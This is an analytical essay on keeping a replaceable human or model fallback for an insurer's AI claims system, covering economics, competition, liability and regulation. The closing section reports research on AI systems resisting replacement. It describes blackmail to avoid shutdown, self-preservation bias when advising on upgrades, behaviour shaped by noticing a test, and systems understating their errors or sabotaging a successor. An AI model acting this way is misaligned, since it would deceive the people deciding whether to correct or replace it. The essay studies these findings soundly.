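The upkeep costs $5 a claim when spread over 100,000 claims a year. A competitor that stops paying it has little reason to cut prices if its profits are comfortable, because much of the upkeep is a fixed cost. It is more likely to cut prices in a crowded market where they barely cover costs. Customers will then mostly choose the cheaper policy, since they can't see which insurer is prepared to replace its AI system.

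If the insurer matches the lower price, it earns $0.5 million a year less. An insurer that normally makes $3 million a year can afford that indefinitely, but one that only breaks even has to use its reserves. With $5 million in reserve, it could pay for six years of upkeep and still have the $2 million it needs to switch to a working fallback. The chance of a trigger in those six years is about 45 percent, so it would probably have to cancel the fallback before using it. With $8 million, it could pay for 12 years of upkeep, and the chance of a trigger in that time would be 70 percent.

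Small insurers are at a further disadvantage. A competitor with a million claims a year would pay about a tenth as much per claim for the same tests, contract and drills, although it would need more handlers.

A prepared insurer that lasts until a trigger may win new customers as well as avoid a loss, because some customers will leave competitors that can't settle claims. Winning business worth $4 million would add 0.1 × 0.8 × 4, or $0.32 million a year, to the average value of the fallback. The fewer competitors have a fallback, the more business a prepared insurer can win, so at least one insurer may have reason to keep its fallback when the others drop theirs. But if the competitors use a different supplier, a trigger that stops only the insurer's own model will bring it no new customers.

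### Losses that fall on other people

So far, the insurer's owners have borne the whole $12 million loss from an unprepared replacement. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. If the owners can lose at most $4 million, a working fallback reduces their loss only from $4 million to $2 million. On average it saves them

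0.1 × 0.8 × (4 − 2) = $0.16 million a year

That is far less than the $0.5 million upkeep, so they would rather cancel it. Yet the fallback reduces total losses by $0.8 million a year. Without it, the other $0.64 million would fall on policyholders who are paid late or not in full, on other creditors, and on whoever finances any fund that pays a failed insurer's claims. These people benefit from the fallback without paying for it. The owners would pay for it out of self-interest only if they had at least $8.25 million to lose.

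Bauer draws on work from the 1980s by Shavell and Summers, who showed that a firm's effective liability cannot exceed the assets that claimants can reach, whatever the law awards them. Insurance can raise that limit, but since January 2026 some insurers have excluded losses caused by generative AI from their policies. Bauer models firms that sell expert work done with AI, in 24 combinations of six types of work and four jurisdictions. A firm's assets limit what it can credibly promise to pay more tightly than the law does in three combinations with insurance, and in 11 with the exclusions. Bauer does not claim to have estimated the model's parameters, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the count.

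Competition can make this problem worse by reducing what the owners have to lose. At a discount rate of 8 percent, profits of $1 million a year forever are worth $12.5 million, which is enough for the owners to want the fallback. If competition halves those profits, they are worth $6.25 million, and the fallback saves the owners only $0.34 million a year.

The owners' incentive weakens further if they expect a rescue. Suppose they can lose $4 million but see an even chance that the government would cover their loss if the insurer failed. Their average loss from an unprepared replacement is then $2 million, the same as with a working fallback, so preparation saves them nothing. A rescue that paid only policyholders would not change the owners' calculation, but it would give customers less reason to look for a prepared insurer.

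A government is more likely to step in when a dozen insurers stop paying in the same week than when one does. An insurer that hopes for a rescue therefore has a reason to use the same model as its competitors.

Managers have a similar reason to do what everyone else does. If an insurer fails alone, its finance director will probably have to explain why there was no fallback, but if all its competitors fail too, the director can say that nobody in the industry was prepared. A director who pays for a fallback has to explain every year why the insurer's costs are higher than its competitors'.

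### When everyone needs the same substitute

Suppose 20 insurers use the same AI model and each would fall back on the same second model, whose supplier can take on only five of them at short notice. If the first model stops for everyone, some insurers with a fallback will be unable to use it. The next table assumes that capacity goes to insurers at random, that every trigger stops the first model for all 20, and that the other figures are unchanged.

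| Insurers that keep the fallback | Readiness of each | Total upkeep per year | Total average saving per year | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | $2.5 million | $4 million | $1.5 million |
| 8 | 0.50 | $4 million | $4 million | 0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | $10 million | $4 million | −$6 million |

A sixth insurer would expect to save $0.67 million a year by keeping the fallback, more than it pays in upkeep. But that saving would come entirely from the other five, because the supplier has room for only five. Insurers have a reason to keep joining until there are eight, when upkeep cancels the whole gain. Here competition leads to too many fallbacks of the same kind, and the money would do more good if some insurers prepared a different one.

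Capacity for an open-weight model is less likely to run short, because many companies can host it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that some open models had more than 20 hosts, and that the number of companies hosting AI models rose from 27 to 90 during 2025. These companies may still compete for the same chips in an emergency.

Experienced handlers can also become scarce. An insurer that has only a list of former handlers may find that five competitors are calling the same people. An insurer that employs its own handlers avoids this and leaves more freelancers for everyone else. Since nobody pays the insurer for that benefit, insurers will tend to employ fewer handlers than would be best for the industry.

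### What option games show about rivalry

Option games combine real options with game theory, so the value of waiting depends on what competitors do. *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments*, by Smit and Trigeorgis, reuses Trigeorgis's project, which is worth $100 million today and will be worth either $180 million or $60 million in a year, but changes the cost to $80 million. Investing now gains $20 million. A firm with the exclusive right to the project should wait and invest only if the value rises to $180 million, which makes the opportunity worth $37 million.

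If two firms share the opportunity and both wait, each firm's half is worth $18.5 million. If only one invests, it gets $20 million and the other gets nothing. If both invest, they split the $20 million equally. Each firm does better by investing, whether or not the other does, so both invest and each gets $10 million instead of $18.5 million. Smit and Trigeorgis call this a "panic equilibrium".

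Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010) review many such models in *Strategic investment under uncertainty*. In Grenadier's 2002 model, the right to wait loses value as the number of competing firms grows. Novy-Marx disputed this in 2007 with a model in which firms differ in size. Back and Paulsen objected in 2009 that firms in Grenadier's model cannot respond to each other's investments, and that their strategies would no longer be an equilibrium if they could. Adding a rival can also delay investment. In another model in the review, the first firm to enter a market does so later when there are three firms than when there are two.

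A firm that waits to enter a market may lose the market to a rival, but an insurer can still replace its AI system after a competitor has replaced its own, unless both need the same scarce substitute. The insurer can nevertheless fall into the same trap as Smit and Trigeorgis's two firms.

Suppose two insurers each have $0.5 million a year to spend on either a fallback or a price cut. The fallback saves $0.8 million a year on average. A price cut takes business worth $1 million a year in profit from the other insurer, unless both cut prices, in which case neither gains. The table shows what the first insurer gets, before subtracting the $0.5 million it spends either way.

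| The insurer's choice | If its rival keeps a fallback | If its rival cuts prices |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a fallback | $0.8 million | −$0.2 million |
| Cut prices | $1 million | 0 |

Both insurers cut their prices and end up with nothing, although each would have had $0.8 million if both had kept their fallbacks. The result depends on how readily customers switch insurers. If a price cut won business worth only $0.6 million, each insurer would do better to keep its fallback whatever the other did.

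Models of leaving a market give the opposite result on timing. In Sparla's 2004 model, two firms in a declining market both stay longer than a monopolist would, because each hopes the other will leave first. This doesn't carry over directly to the insurer, which is leaving a supplier and gains nothing from having that supplier to itself. But Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues also describe a model in which firms learn from a rival's investment, so it can be worth waiting for the rival to go first. An insurer considering a new AI model could likewise let a competitor discover the model's faults.

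When a ban forces every insurer to switch, waiting is a mistake because the first to reach the second supplier get its spare capacity. Competition may therefore make insurers too slow to replace a system by choice, yet cause them to rush when they are forced to replace it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. As AI gets better at that work, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose ground to firms that let AI decide more. People could then lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize power.

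Part of their argument, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment", applies directly to keeping a human fallback. People and firms stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, even if AI can't yet do the work. A graduate who expects AI to settle claims in ten years has little reason to become a claims handler. Handlers then become scarcer and more expensive, which strengthens the case for relying on AI.

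An insurer that dismisses its handlers can later hire some from a competitor, but not if every insurer has dismissed theirs. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect governments to step in reliably, because firms that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives a reason to doubt that everyone would lose power this way. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and receive their profits. The post therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in a few people's hands, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they don't reliably pursue what people want.

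This is a serious objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it does little to show that people could still replace the AI. The insurer's shareholders could grow rich from a claims system even if nobody knew how to handle claims without it.

Another objection in the post is that Kulveit and colleagues do not show how strong the competitive pressure would be. Governments can regulate companies, and only a few states and AI companies would have to coordinate. This objection also applies to the insurer. Whether competition forces it to drop its fallback depends on its profits, its reserves and how readily its customers switch insurers, so a general claim that competition rewards cutting human involvement is not enough to show that the insurer would have to do so.

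The post is less convincing when it suggests dealing with the problems as they emerge, on the grounds that gradual change gives people time to understand it. An insurer may not notice that it lacks capable claims handlers until it loses its AI system, and training new ones could take years.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also organize against technologies, and the resulting conflict can slow or reverse their adoption. For example, customers might insist on human claims handlers, or staff might strike to keep their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but argue that pressure in one part of society weakens resistance in the others. Neither paper measures how strong resistance would be, and Jedlička uses historical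 comparisons mainly to illustrate patterns, not to predict what will happen with AI.

### Readiness that pays without a trigger

Competition would discourage preparation less if being prepared also saved money in ordinary years, which it can do by improving the insurer's bargaining position. In the earlier example of a chosen replacement, switching cost $1 million with preparation and $3.5 million without. Over a three-year contract, a supplier could therefore charge an unprepared insurer up to $1.17 million a year more than an equally good rival would before switching became worthwhile, but a prepared insurer only $0.33 million a year more.

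Preparation therefore protects the insurer from up to $0.83 million a year in higher prices. If the supplier would otherwise take 60 percent of that, the savings would cover the upkeep of preparation even if no trigger occurred. A supplier competing hard for new customers might take much less, especially if it couldn't charge existing customers a different price.

A prepared insurer can also move to a cheaper model. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. If the open model did the work equally well, an insurer that spent $600,000 a year on a closed model would save $540,000 by switching, slightly more than the upkeep of staying prepared. With a bill of $100,000, it would save only $90,000.

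However, closed models have kept most of the work on OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage there, found that, across different models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. That comparison probably understates the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more. When Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same model, a 10 percent lower price was associated with slightly more than 10 percent more use. Customers may be much more willing to switch hosting companies than to switch models.

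Large companies probably switch models less readily than these figures suggest. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) predicts that those that have tested a model within their own systems will switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

### Using several models and being able to replace one

The figure Messer cited, that the share of enterprises using at least three model families rose from 68 to 81 percent, comes from a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report that 81 percent were using three or more families "in testing or production". Messer's article in Fortune left out the testing and described the enterprises as running them. The figure therefore doesn't establish that most large firms already pay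 for a replacement option.

Including tests can raise the usage figures substantially. In the same survey, 44 percent of companies used Anthropic's models in production, and just over 63 percent used them in production or in tests. Nearly a third of the companies counted as using Anthropic were only testing its models. The share using three model families in production could therefore be well below 81 percent.

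The survey covered 100 executives at very large companies. Wang and colleagues warn that the sample was not random and may over-represent companies that are ahead in adopting AI. Even if both figures came from random samples of 100, the 13-point rise would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

Companies have other reasons to use several model families. An earlier survey, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found that they did so mainly because different models are good at different tasks, although avoiding dependence on one vendor also mattered.

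The 2025 survey also found that switching was getting harder, even though companies were using more models. A year earlier, most companies had been designing their applications so that they could swap models. Then they began building agents that carry out many steps, and changing one step can disrupt later ones. One executive said that all the company's prompts had been tuned for OpenAI and that changing models could now take a lot of engineering time.

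Demirer and colleagues studied usage records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these firms used a single model for over 90 percent of their work. They conclude that firms were mostly experimenting.

These records count models rather than suppliers, so a firm using two OpenAI models appears to have more than one supplier, although a ban on OpenAI would stop it from using either. They also omit any model that a firm buys elsewhere.

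But a firm that gives 90 percent of its work to one model may still be prepared. The insurer's warm standby handles only 2 percent of claims, so the insurer would look like one of these experimenting firms. Its fallback is valuable because the second model settles the same kind of claims as the first and has taken over from it in drills. Neither the surveys nor the usage records measure either of these things.

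## Can law, insurance or contracts make organizations keep the option?

Outsiders can't tell whether an insurer's fallback works until a trigger occurs, because even an insurer with an unusable fallback can have a second contract, a plan and a list of claims handlers. Suppose customers would pay an extra $8 a claim for a working fallback, and maintaining one costs $5 a claim. If customers think only half of the insurers that advertise a fallback have one that works, they will pay only $4 extra. An insurer that maintains a working fallback then loses $1 a claim, while one that has only the paperwork earns $4.

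Supervisors and liability insurers can ask to see more than customers can, but they need staff who understand what they see. Tran notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them.

AI also makes good work less useful as evidence of skill. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer cites a 2025 study of an online labor market by Galdin and Silbert. Written applications helped predict whether a freelancer would complete a job successfully until language models arrived, after which they predicted almost nothing. Galdin and Silbert estimate that without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often.

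### A promise to pay for mistakes

A firm can show hidden skill by making a promise that would be expensive for a firm without it. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models firms that sell expert work done with AI and promise to pay if an error gets through. This paper and its companions, *The Institutional Window* and *Three Ceilings*, are theoretical, and their numbers illustrate the models rather than measure any market. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, which might gain from more demand for audits.

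Suppose a radiology practice promises a client $100,000 for any proven error. In Bauer's illustration, the AI fails on a quarter of jobs. Skilled staff correct the failure in about 84 percent of those jobs and unskilled staff in about 17 percent, and clients can prove 60 percent of the failures that remain. The promise therefore costs a skilled practice an average of 0.25 × 0.16 × 0.6 × $100,000, or $2,400 a job, and an unskilled one $12,450. If clients pay $6,000 more for a job with the promise, a skilled practice would gain $3,600 a job by making it and an unskilled one would lose $6,450. Only the skilled practice makes the promise, so clients can treat it as evidence of skill.

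A practice with only $100,000 to spare can't credibly promise more on its own. With liability insurance, it could promise $1 million and pay a tenth of each claim itself. Suppose half of all practices are skilled and the underwriter, the company that sells the insurance, doesn't inspect them, so it has to charge every practice the same premium. The next table uses Bauer's rates but leaves out the underwriter's markup and fixed costs.

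| Promise | Average cost to a skilled practice | Average cost to an unskilled practice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, uninsured | $2,400 | $12,450 | $10,050 |
| $1 million, nine-tenths insured, no inspection | $69,225 | $79,275 | $10,050 |
| $1 million, nine-tenths insured, full inspection | $24,000 | $124,500 | $100,500 |

The promise works as a signal when the extra fee lies between the two practices' costs of making it. Insurance without inspection makes the promise ten times larger but does not widen that range, because each practice now bears only a tenth of the cost of its own failures. The range moves up instead, so clients must be willing to pay about $70,000 extra. The skilled practice also pays a premium of $66,825 for cover that costs the underwriter $21,600. Its premium won't fall if its staff get better, which weakens its reason to maintain their skills.

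If the underwriter inspects training records, staffing and drills, it can charge each practice for its own risk. The range of premiums becomes ten times wider, and skilled practices no longer subsidize unskilled ones.

But Bauer's underwriter would not choose to inspect, because inspection costs money and would stop it from overcharging skilled practices. Competition might change this, since a rival that inspected could offer a skilled practice a premium far below $66,825 and still make a profit. Bauer takes the way underwriters set premiums as given, so the model cannot show how far such competition would go. The model also gives only modest support for inspection. With the assumed audit costs, the practice and underwriter together would want audits that reveal a practice's skill 6.5 percent of the time, and counting the clients' gains raises this to only 8 percent.

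Practices may also never start using the promise as a signal. In the model, it can be rational for every practice to offer nothing if clients don't treat an unfamiliar promise as evidence of skill. Actual contracts look more like this outcome. *The Institutional Window* cites a benchmark of 16,140 business-software agreements, of which 99 percent limited liability to a multiple of the fees. Of those, 96 percent set the limit equal to the fees. Because nearly every supplier offers the same limit, buyers can't learn much about a supplier from it.

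A promise about mistakes also shows only that people can catch the AI's errors, not that they could work without it. The insurer would have to promise something else, such as $10 million to policyholders if losing its AI system stops it from paying claims on time. If it loses the system once every ten years on average and its fallback works eight times in ten, that promise would cost an average of $0.2 million a year. An insurer with a paper fallback that works one time in ten would expect to pay $0.9 million a year. The $0.7 million difference is more than the $0.5 million annual upkeep of a real fallback, so faking one would cost more than maintaining it. But if the insurer could pay only $4 million after losing its system, the difference would shrink to $0.28 million, which is less than the upkeep, and an unprepared insurer could afford to make the same promise.

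### What a promise can be worth

In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer sets out when such a promise can work. If a client can prove a failure with probability θ, the promise must be at least the loss, *v*, divided by θ to compensate the client in full on average. It can't exceed what the firm is able to pay, *L*, or the largest multiple of the loss that a court will enforce, *m*:

*v*/θ ≤ the smaller of *L* and *mv*

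Suppose clients can prove half of all failures, the firm can pay up to $2 million, and courts enforce payments of up to three times the loss. The firm must then promise to pay twice the loss, so it can cover jobs worth up to $1 million. The court's limit is the tighter one for jobs worth less than about $667,000, and the firm's $2 million is the tighter one for larger jobs.

The limit that courts place on payments for breaking a promise depends on the country. In the United States, Bauer puts it at about the size of the loss, so the payment can't be set high enough to make up for failures that clients can't prove. English courts are more flexible, and recently upheld a default interest rate four times the standard rate. German law gives merchants wide freedom in terms they negotiate individually but much less in standard terms.

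Failures are harder to prove if the client checks the work with the same AI model that produced it. Suppose a reviewer could normally prove 80 percent of failures, but 60 percent of failures come from errors common to a model's users, and the reviewer can't recognize half of those. The share that clients can prove falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or 56 percent, and the promise needed rises from 1.25 to 1.79 times the loss. Better records help little when the reviewer can't recognize the mistake, so Bauer recommends reviewers that don't share a model or provider with the system they check.

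With a moderate amount of model sharing, the promise can work in 12 of Bauer's 24 combinations of job and country when liability insurance covers AI, and in four when it doesn't. The figure of four assumes that a firm's own money equals 15 percent of its former insurance cover. At 25 percent, the figure rises to ten, so the size of the effect depends heavily on that guess.

Whether liability can serve as a signal also depends on the occupation. In *The Institutional Window*, an individual social worker could pay only about €2,500 toward €40,000 of harm, so no promise to pay would be credible. German law caps auditors' liability for ordinary negligence, at €1.5 million for an ordinary limited company, and doesn't let them change the cap by contract. In Britain's National Health Service, a shared fund pays for clinical negligence. Bauer treats the fund's charges as unrelated to each hospital's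 skill, which would remove the signal even though patients can still sue.

### Existing duties

If firms can't prove they have a working fallback, regulators can require one. A requirement would also stop firms from gaining an advantage over competitors by dropping their fallbacks. Three sets of rules already require or support some of this.

| | DORA (EU) | SS2/21 (UK) | Data Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
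| Status | In force, applied since January 2025 | Supervisory expectations, with compliance due since March 2022 | In force, applied since September 2025 |
| Does it cover an AI model? | Yes, when a supplier provides it as a continuing service | Yes, with controls that depend on its importance | Probably, when the supplier hosts it |
| Does it require testing? | Yes, for critical or important functions | Yes, for material outsourcing, as far as possible | No |
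| Does it reach human skill? | No explicit duty to keep people able to do the work | Only as something to plan for | No |

The European Union's *DORA regulation* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have a strategy for leaving suppliers of services that support critical or important functions, without disrupting their business or harming their clients. The strategy must allow for a decline in the supplier's quality as well as its failure, so it should cover a model that still runs but gets worse. Firms must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service to another supplier or back in-house.

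Shelby has no doubt that DORA's broad definition of the services it covers includes AI systems that support a financial service. Shelby suspects that many firms still don't plan for losing these systems, because the teams that check AI for fairness and accuracy rarely share a register with the teams that plan for disruption. Shelby infers this from how firms are organized rather than from a count of firms without plans.

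Exit plans under DORA must be "sufficiently tested", which is open to interpretation. The European Union's (2024) later technical standard is more specific about continuity plans, which firms must test against severe but plausible scenarios. An insurer could comply with the exit rule by planning to bring claims handling back in-house, even if its remaining handlers had not settled a claim for years. A good test would expose that problem, but a tabletop discussion might not.

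In Britain, the PRA's *SS2/21* sets out what the regulator expects of banks and insurers. It lists off-the-shelf machine-learning models among purchases that may not count as outsourcing. But if such a purchase is important or risky, the firm's controls should be as strong as those for equally important outsourcing. An AI system that settles claims every day for an insurer would probably count as outsourcing anyway, since it does work the insurer would otherwise do itself.

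The PRA wants firms to identify the skills a stressed exit would need and to test their plans as soon as practical. It found that some insurers had contracts that would transfer the supplier's employees to the insurer, and it considered this good practice. Such contracts work when the supplier employs clerks to administer policies, but an AI company has no such staff to transfer.

The Data Act gives customers of cloud services the right to end one contract, sign another and move their data, according to *Chapter VI*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the text. Customers can be required to give no more than two months' notice, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days. From January 12, 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching. The act covers on-demand access to shared computing resources, which probably includes a hosted AI model but not one that the insurer runs on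 its own machines. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) offers guidance but states that its answers are not authoritative.

These rights would help the insurer less with its AI model than with its stored files. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a customer can take essentially the data it uploaded, and that suppliers can exclude their trade secrets. The insurer would probably have to leave behind a fine-tuned version of a closed model. Suppliers of basic infrastructure must also help a customer get comparable results from the new service, but only for features that both services offer, according to DATUREX's *Recital 86*. Hannes Snellman's text of Article 30 shows that this duty does not extend to suppliers of software. The act can therefore make leaving cheaper, but it doesn't make the insurer prepare to leave.

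None of the three sets a minimum amount of practice for people. Such a rule is possible, since US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. But it preserves only the skills people must practice, which for these pilots do not include navigation. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, though for many of them only from December 2027, and overseeing an AI system is a different job from working without one.

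### Paying for standby

Electricity grids need some power stations for only a few hours a year, too few for the owners to cover their costs by selling power. Since 2014, Britain has held auctions in which owners compete for payments for keeping their plants available. Electricity suppliers fund the payments and pass the cost on to their customers. Each owner must demonstrate its plant's output on three days every winter and pays a penalty if it fails to deliver in an emergency. But owners choose which days count, so a plant can pass the test even if it couldn't have run on other days.

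During a cold spell in January 2014, about 22 percent of generating capacity was out of action at PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States. PJM then raised its payments to generators for being available and its penalties for failing to deliver, but about 24 percent of capacity failed in a storm in December 2022. Most of the lost capacity was at gas plants, because the cold froze equipment and interrupted gas supplies just as people needed more heat. PJM charged about $1.8 billion in penalties and later settled for roughly a third less. PJM now credits each type of plant with the capacity it is likely to deliver in the riskiest hours.

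An insurance supervisor could make the same mistake by counting 20 fallbacks as separate when they all depend on one supplier. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and show it to supervisors on request, so a supervisor could at least check for a shared supplier.

Armed forces sometimes pay to keep a production line open between orders, partly to preserve the workers' skills. The government is often the only buyer, and placing a small order is the most convincing way to test whether the line still works. In 2022, the United States wanted to replace Stinger anti-aircraft missiles it had sent to Ukraine, but it had not bought new ones for about 18 years. Raytheon's chief executive, Greg Hayes, told investors that some parts were no longer available and the company would have to redesign some of the electronics. Raytheon also brought back retired employees to teach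 current ones how to build the missile.

Britain had similar trouble after a long gap in submarine design. Its Astute class ran years late, and the builder needed help from Electric Boat, an American submarine maker.

Paying for an idle production line can also become a favor to local voters. In 2012, the US Army wanted to pause production at its tank plant in Lima, Ohio, but Congress kept paying for tanks the Army said it didn't need. The spending looks less wasteful now, because Poland ordered 250 tanks in 2022 and the plant was still there to build them. A supervisor who paid insurers to keep claims handlers would face similar lobbying.

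The payment would have to cover only part of the upkeep. If the insurer's owners can lose at most $4 million, the fallback already saves them $0.16 million a year, so a payment of just over $0.34 million would be enough for them to keep it. A levy on policies could fund that. But if the insurer only needed a plan to qualify, it could take the money and dismiss the handlers, so the payment would have to depend on a test of the fallback.

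### Objections to a duty

When an organization has a duty to have an exit plan, the easiest way to comply is to write a document. According to Copla, a compliance vendor whose view is reported in RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, most financial institutions think a right to terminate and a notice period are enough. Copla has an interest in finding customers unprepared, so it may overstate how many think this.

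Timed drills on a date the supervisor chooses would make this harder. A few passes would not prove that a fallback is reliable, but a single drill would have a 90% chance of exposing one that works only one time in ten.

The penalty also has to outweigh the $0.34 million a year the owners would gain by dropping the fallback. A prepared insurer would fail a drill 20 percent of the time and an unprepared one 90 percent. To make keeping the fallback worthwhile, the fine would have to exceed about $2.4 million with a drill every five years, or about $0.5 million with a drill every year. Prepared insurers would sometimes fail and be fined too, so a fair supervisor might allow a second attempt within a month.

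Drills and other upkeep cost small insurers more per claim, but these insurers could share some of the work, such as designing the tests. The PRA already accepts joint audits by firms that use the same supplier. It also expects less of a small bank than of a large one that moves its core systems to the cloud.

A firm's size alone is a poor guide to which of its systems need a fallback. The PRA distinguishes a firm's size and complexity from the harm that losing a particular service would do. A small insurer may need a yearly drill for its only claims system, even though a large insurer needs none for its newsletter tool.

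Small suppliers also face compliance costs. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, points out that the Data Act's switching rules, unlike its other chapters, make no exception for small and medium-sized providers. Taylor Wessing says that contract additions based on the EU's model clauses typically run to 10 or 12 pages, more than it thinks many services need. If such costs drive small AI suppliers out of the market, the rules will leave customers with fewer suppliers to switch to. In November 2025, the Commission proposed lighter rules for some of these suppliers' older contracts.

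Rules can also hold back new technology. A law that required every insurer to employ a fixed number of claims handlers would keep them on even if a simple set of decision rules, or a second model with different faults, became a better fallback. The PRA avoids this by judging whether the service continues and leaving the method to the firm. Similarly, the Data Act doesn't require suppliers to match features that only one of them offers. Suppliers remain free to invent new features, but customers who rely on them get the least help in switching suppliers.

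A rule about results might require the insurer to pay urgent claims within a week of losing its AI system. It could meet that target with people, software or both, and change the mix as AI improves. But meeting it would be weak evidence that the insurer could keep going for six months, when the backlog would be far larger. The supervisor would also need to check how the insurer planned to replace the system for good.

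## What changes if the AI system can influence its own replacement?

Ordinary option pricing assumes that an asset does not influence its holder's decision. A share, for example, cannot alter the reports its owner reads before deciding whether to sell it. Margrabe's formula likewise assumes that neither asset can alter the two assets' values or how much those values might fluctuate.

An AI system can make this assumption false. After a few years, the insurer's system may be writing the monthly error report, maintaining the software that sends it claims, and producing the settlements that engineers use to train the second model. Much of the finance director's evidence about whether to replace the system would then come from the system itself.

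The pricing formula needs one more term to show the effect. A fallback helps only if somebody notices that the system has to go. If *p* is the probability of that, the average yearly saving is

λ*pqD*

For a ban, *p* is 1 because nobody can miss it, but for a slow rise in wrong settlements it may be much lower. Suppose the system's influence cuts *p* from 1 to 0.8, readiness from 0.8 to 0.64 and the saving from $10 million to $8 million. Each falls by a fifth, but together these reductions cut the yearly benefit from $0.8 million to $0.41 million, less than the $0.5 million upkeep.

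### Influence with and without a goal

Most of these changes can happen whether or not the system has any tendency to keep itself in use.

| What changes | With no goal in the system | If the system acted to stay in use |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on its performance | Its reports miss the errors it can't recognize | It understates its errors or overstates a rival's |
| Exercise cost | It maintains code and records that no employee understands | It makes them harder for others to use |
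| Readiness of the fallback | The second model learns from its settlements | It passes a weak fallback or interferes with a good one |
| Willingness to replace it | Users get used to it | It argues for keeping itself |

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) tells evaluators to look for models that sabotage a successor's deployment or make it appear inferior, so the last column is not purely speculative. But the problem in the middle column is probably more common. For example, employees might let the system write code that only it handles well, raising the cost of replacing it from $1 million to $2 million. If a rival is equally likely to prove $4 million better or $4 million worse, and the company switches only if it is better, the average gain from being able to switch falls from $1.5 million to $1 million.

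A system can also use these costs to argue accurately for keeping it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. The training examples argued against replacement by citing accumulated context, adjustment to particular users and unfinished work. In another version, the researchers removed the model's personal stake, and the responses still recommended continuation on operational grounds. An honest estimate of the exercise cost would include the same items, so the finance director can't dismiss them, but should have someone other than the system price them.

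### Models facing replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models from many developers in fictional workplace dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model could try to avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 did this 96 percent of the time, the highest rate among earlier Claude models, and that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done it.

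That zero is hard to interpret. In the Haiku 4.5 system card, the test report published with the model, Anthropic withheld full results on these scenarios because the model often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic therefore did not trust its behavior there to represent what it would do in a real emergency, according to the card as quoted by the programmer Willison. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers later suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in a similar model, Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. So the improvement was probably real but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

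Newer models notice tests more often. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates how this changed the model's behavior. In September, OpenAI cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

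The insurer is more likely to ask its system for advice about an upgrade than to be blackmailed by it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of advice with 23 models and 1,000 invented upgrade decisions. The study gave each model every decision twice with the same benchmark scores, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The replacement scored up to 5 percentage points higher than the system in use, and about 2 points higher on average.

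A model that judges a 2-point gain too small to justify switching should recommend against it whether it is the old system or the new one. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model instead recommended keeping the old system when it *was* the old system and replacing it when it was the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of cases. As the old system, they often cited switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, and as the new one they called the same costs negligible. The rate of these reversals was 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 percent for GPT-5.1 and 61 percent for GPT-5.2.

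A model assigned the part of a candidate may argue the candidate's case, as a lawyer would, so these reversals don't prove that the models have a drive to survive. This hardly matters to the insurer, because the advice would be unreliable either way. The bias was strongest when the two systems were close in quality, so it is a bigger risk when the insurer chooses to replace a system than when it is forced to. The bias also shrank when models reasoned for longer before answering, falling from 86 to 42 percent for one small model, Qwen3-8B. The insurer can run the same check by swapping the roles, and ignore any advice that reverses.

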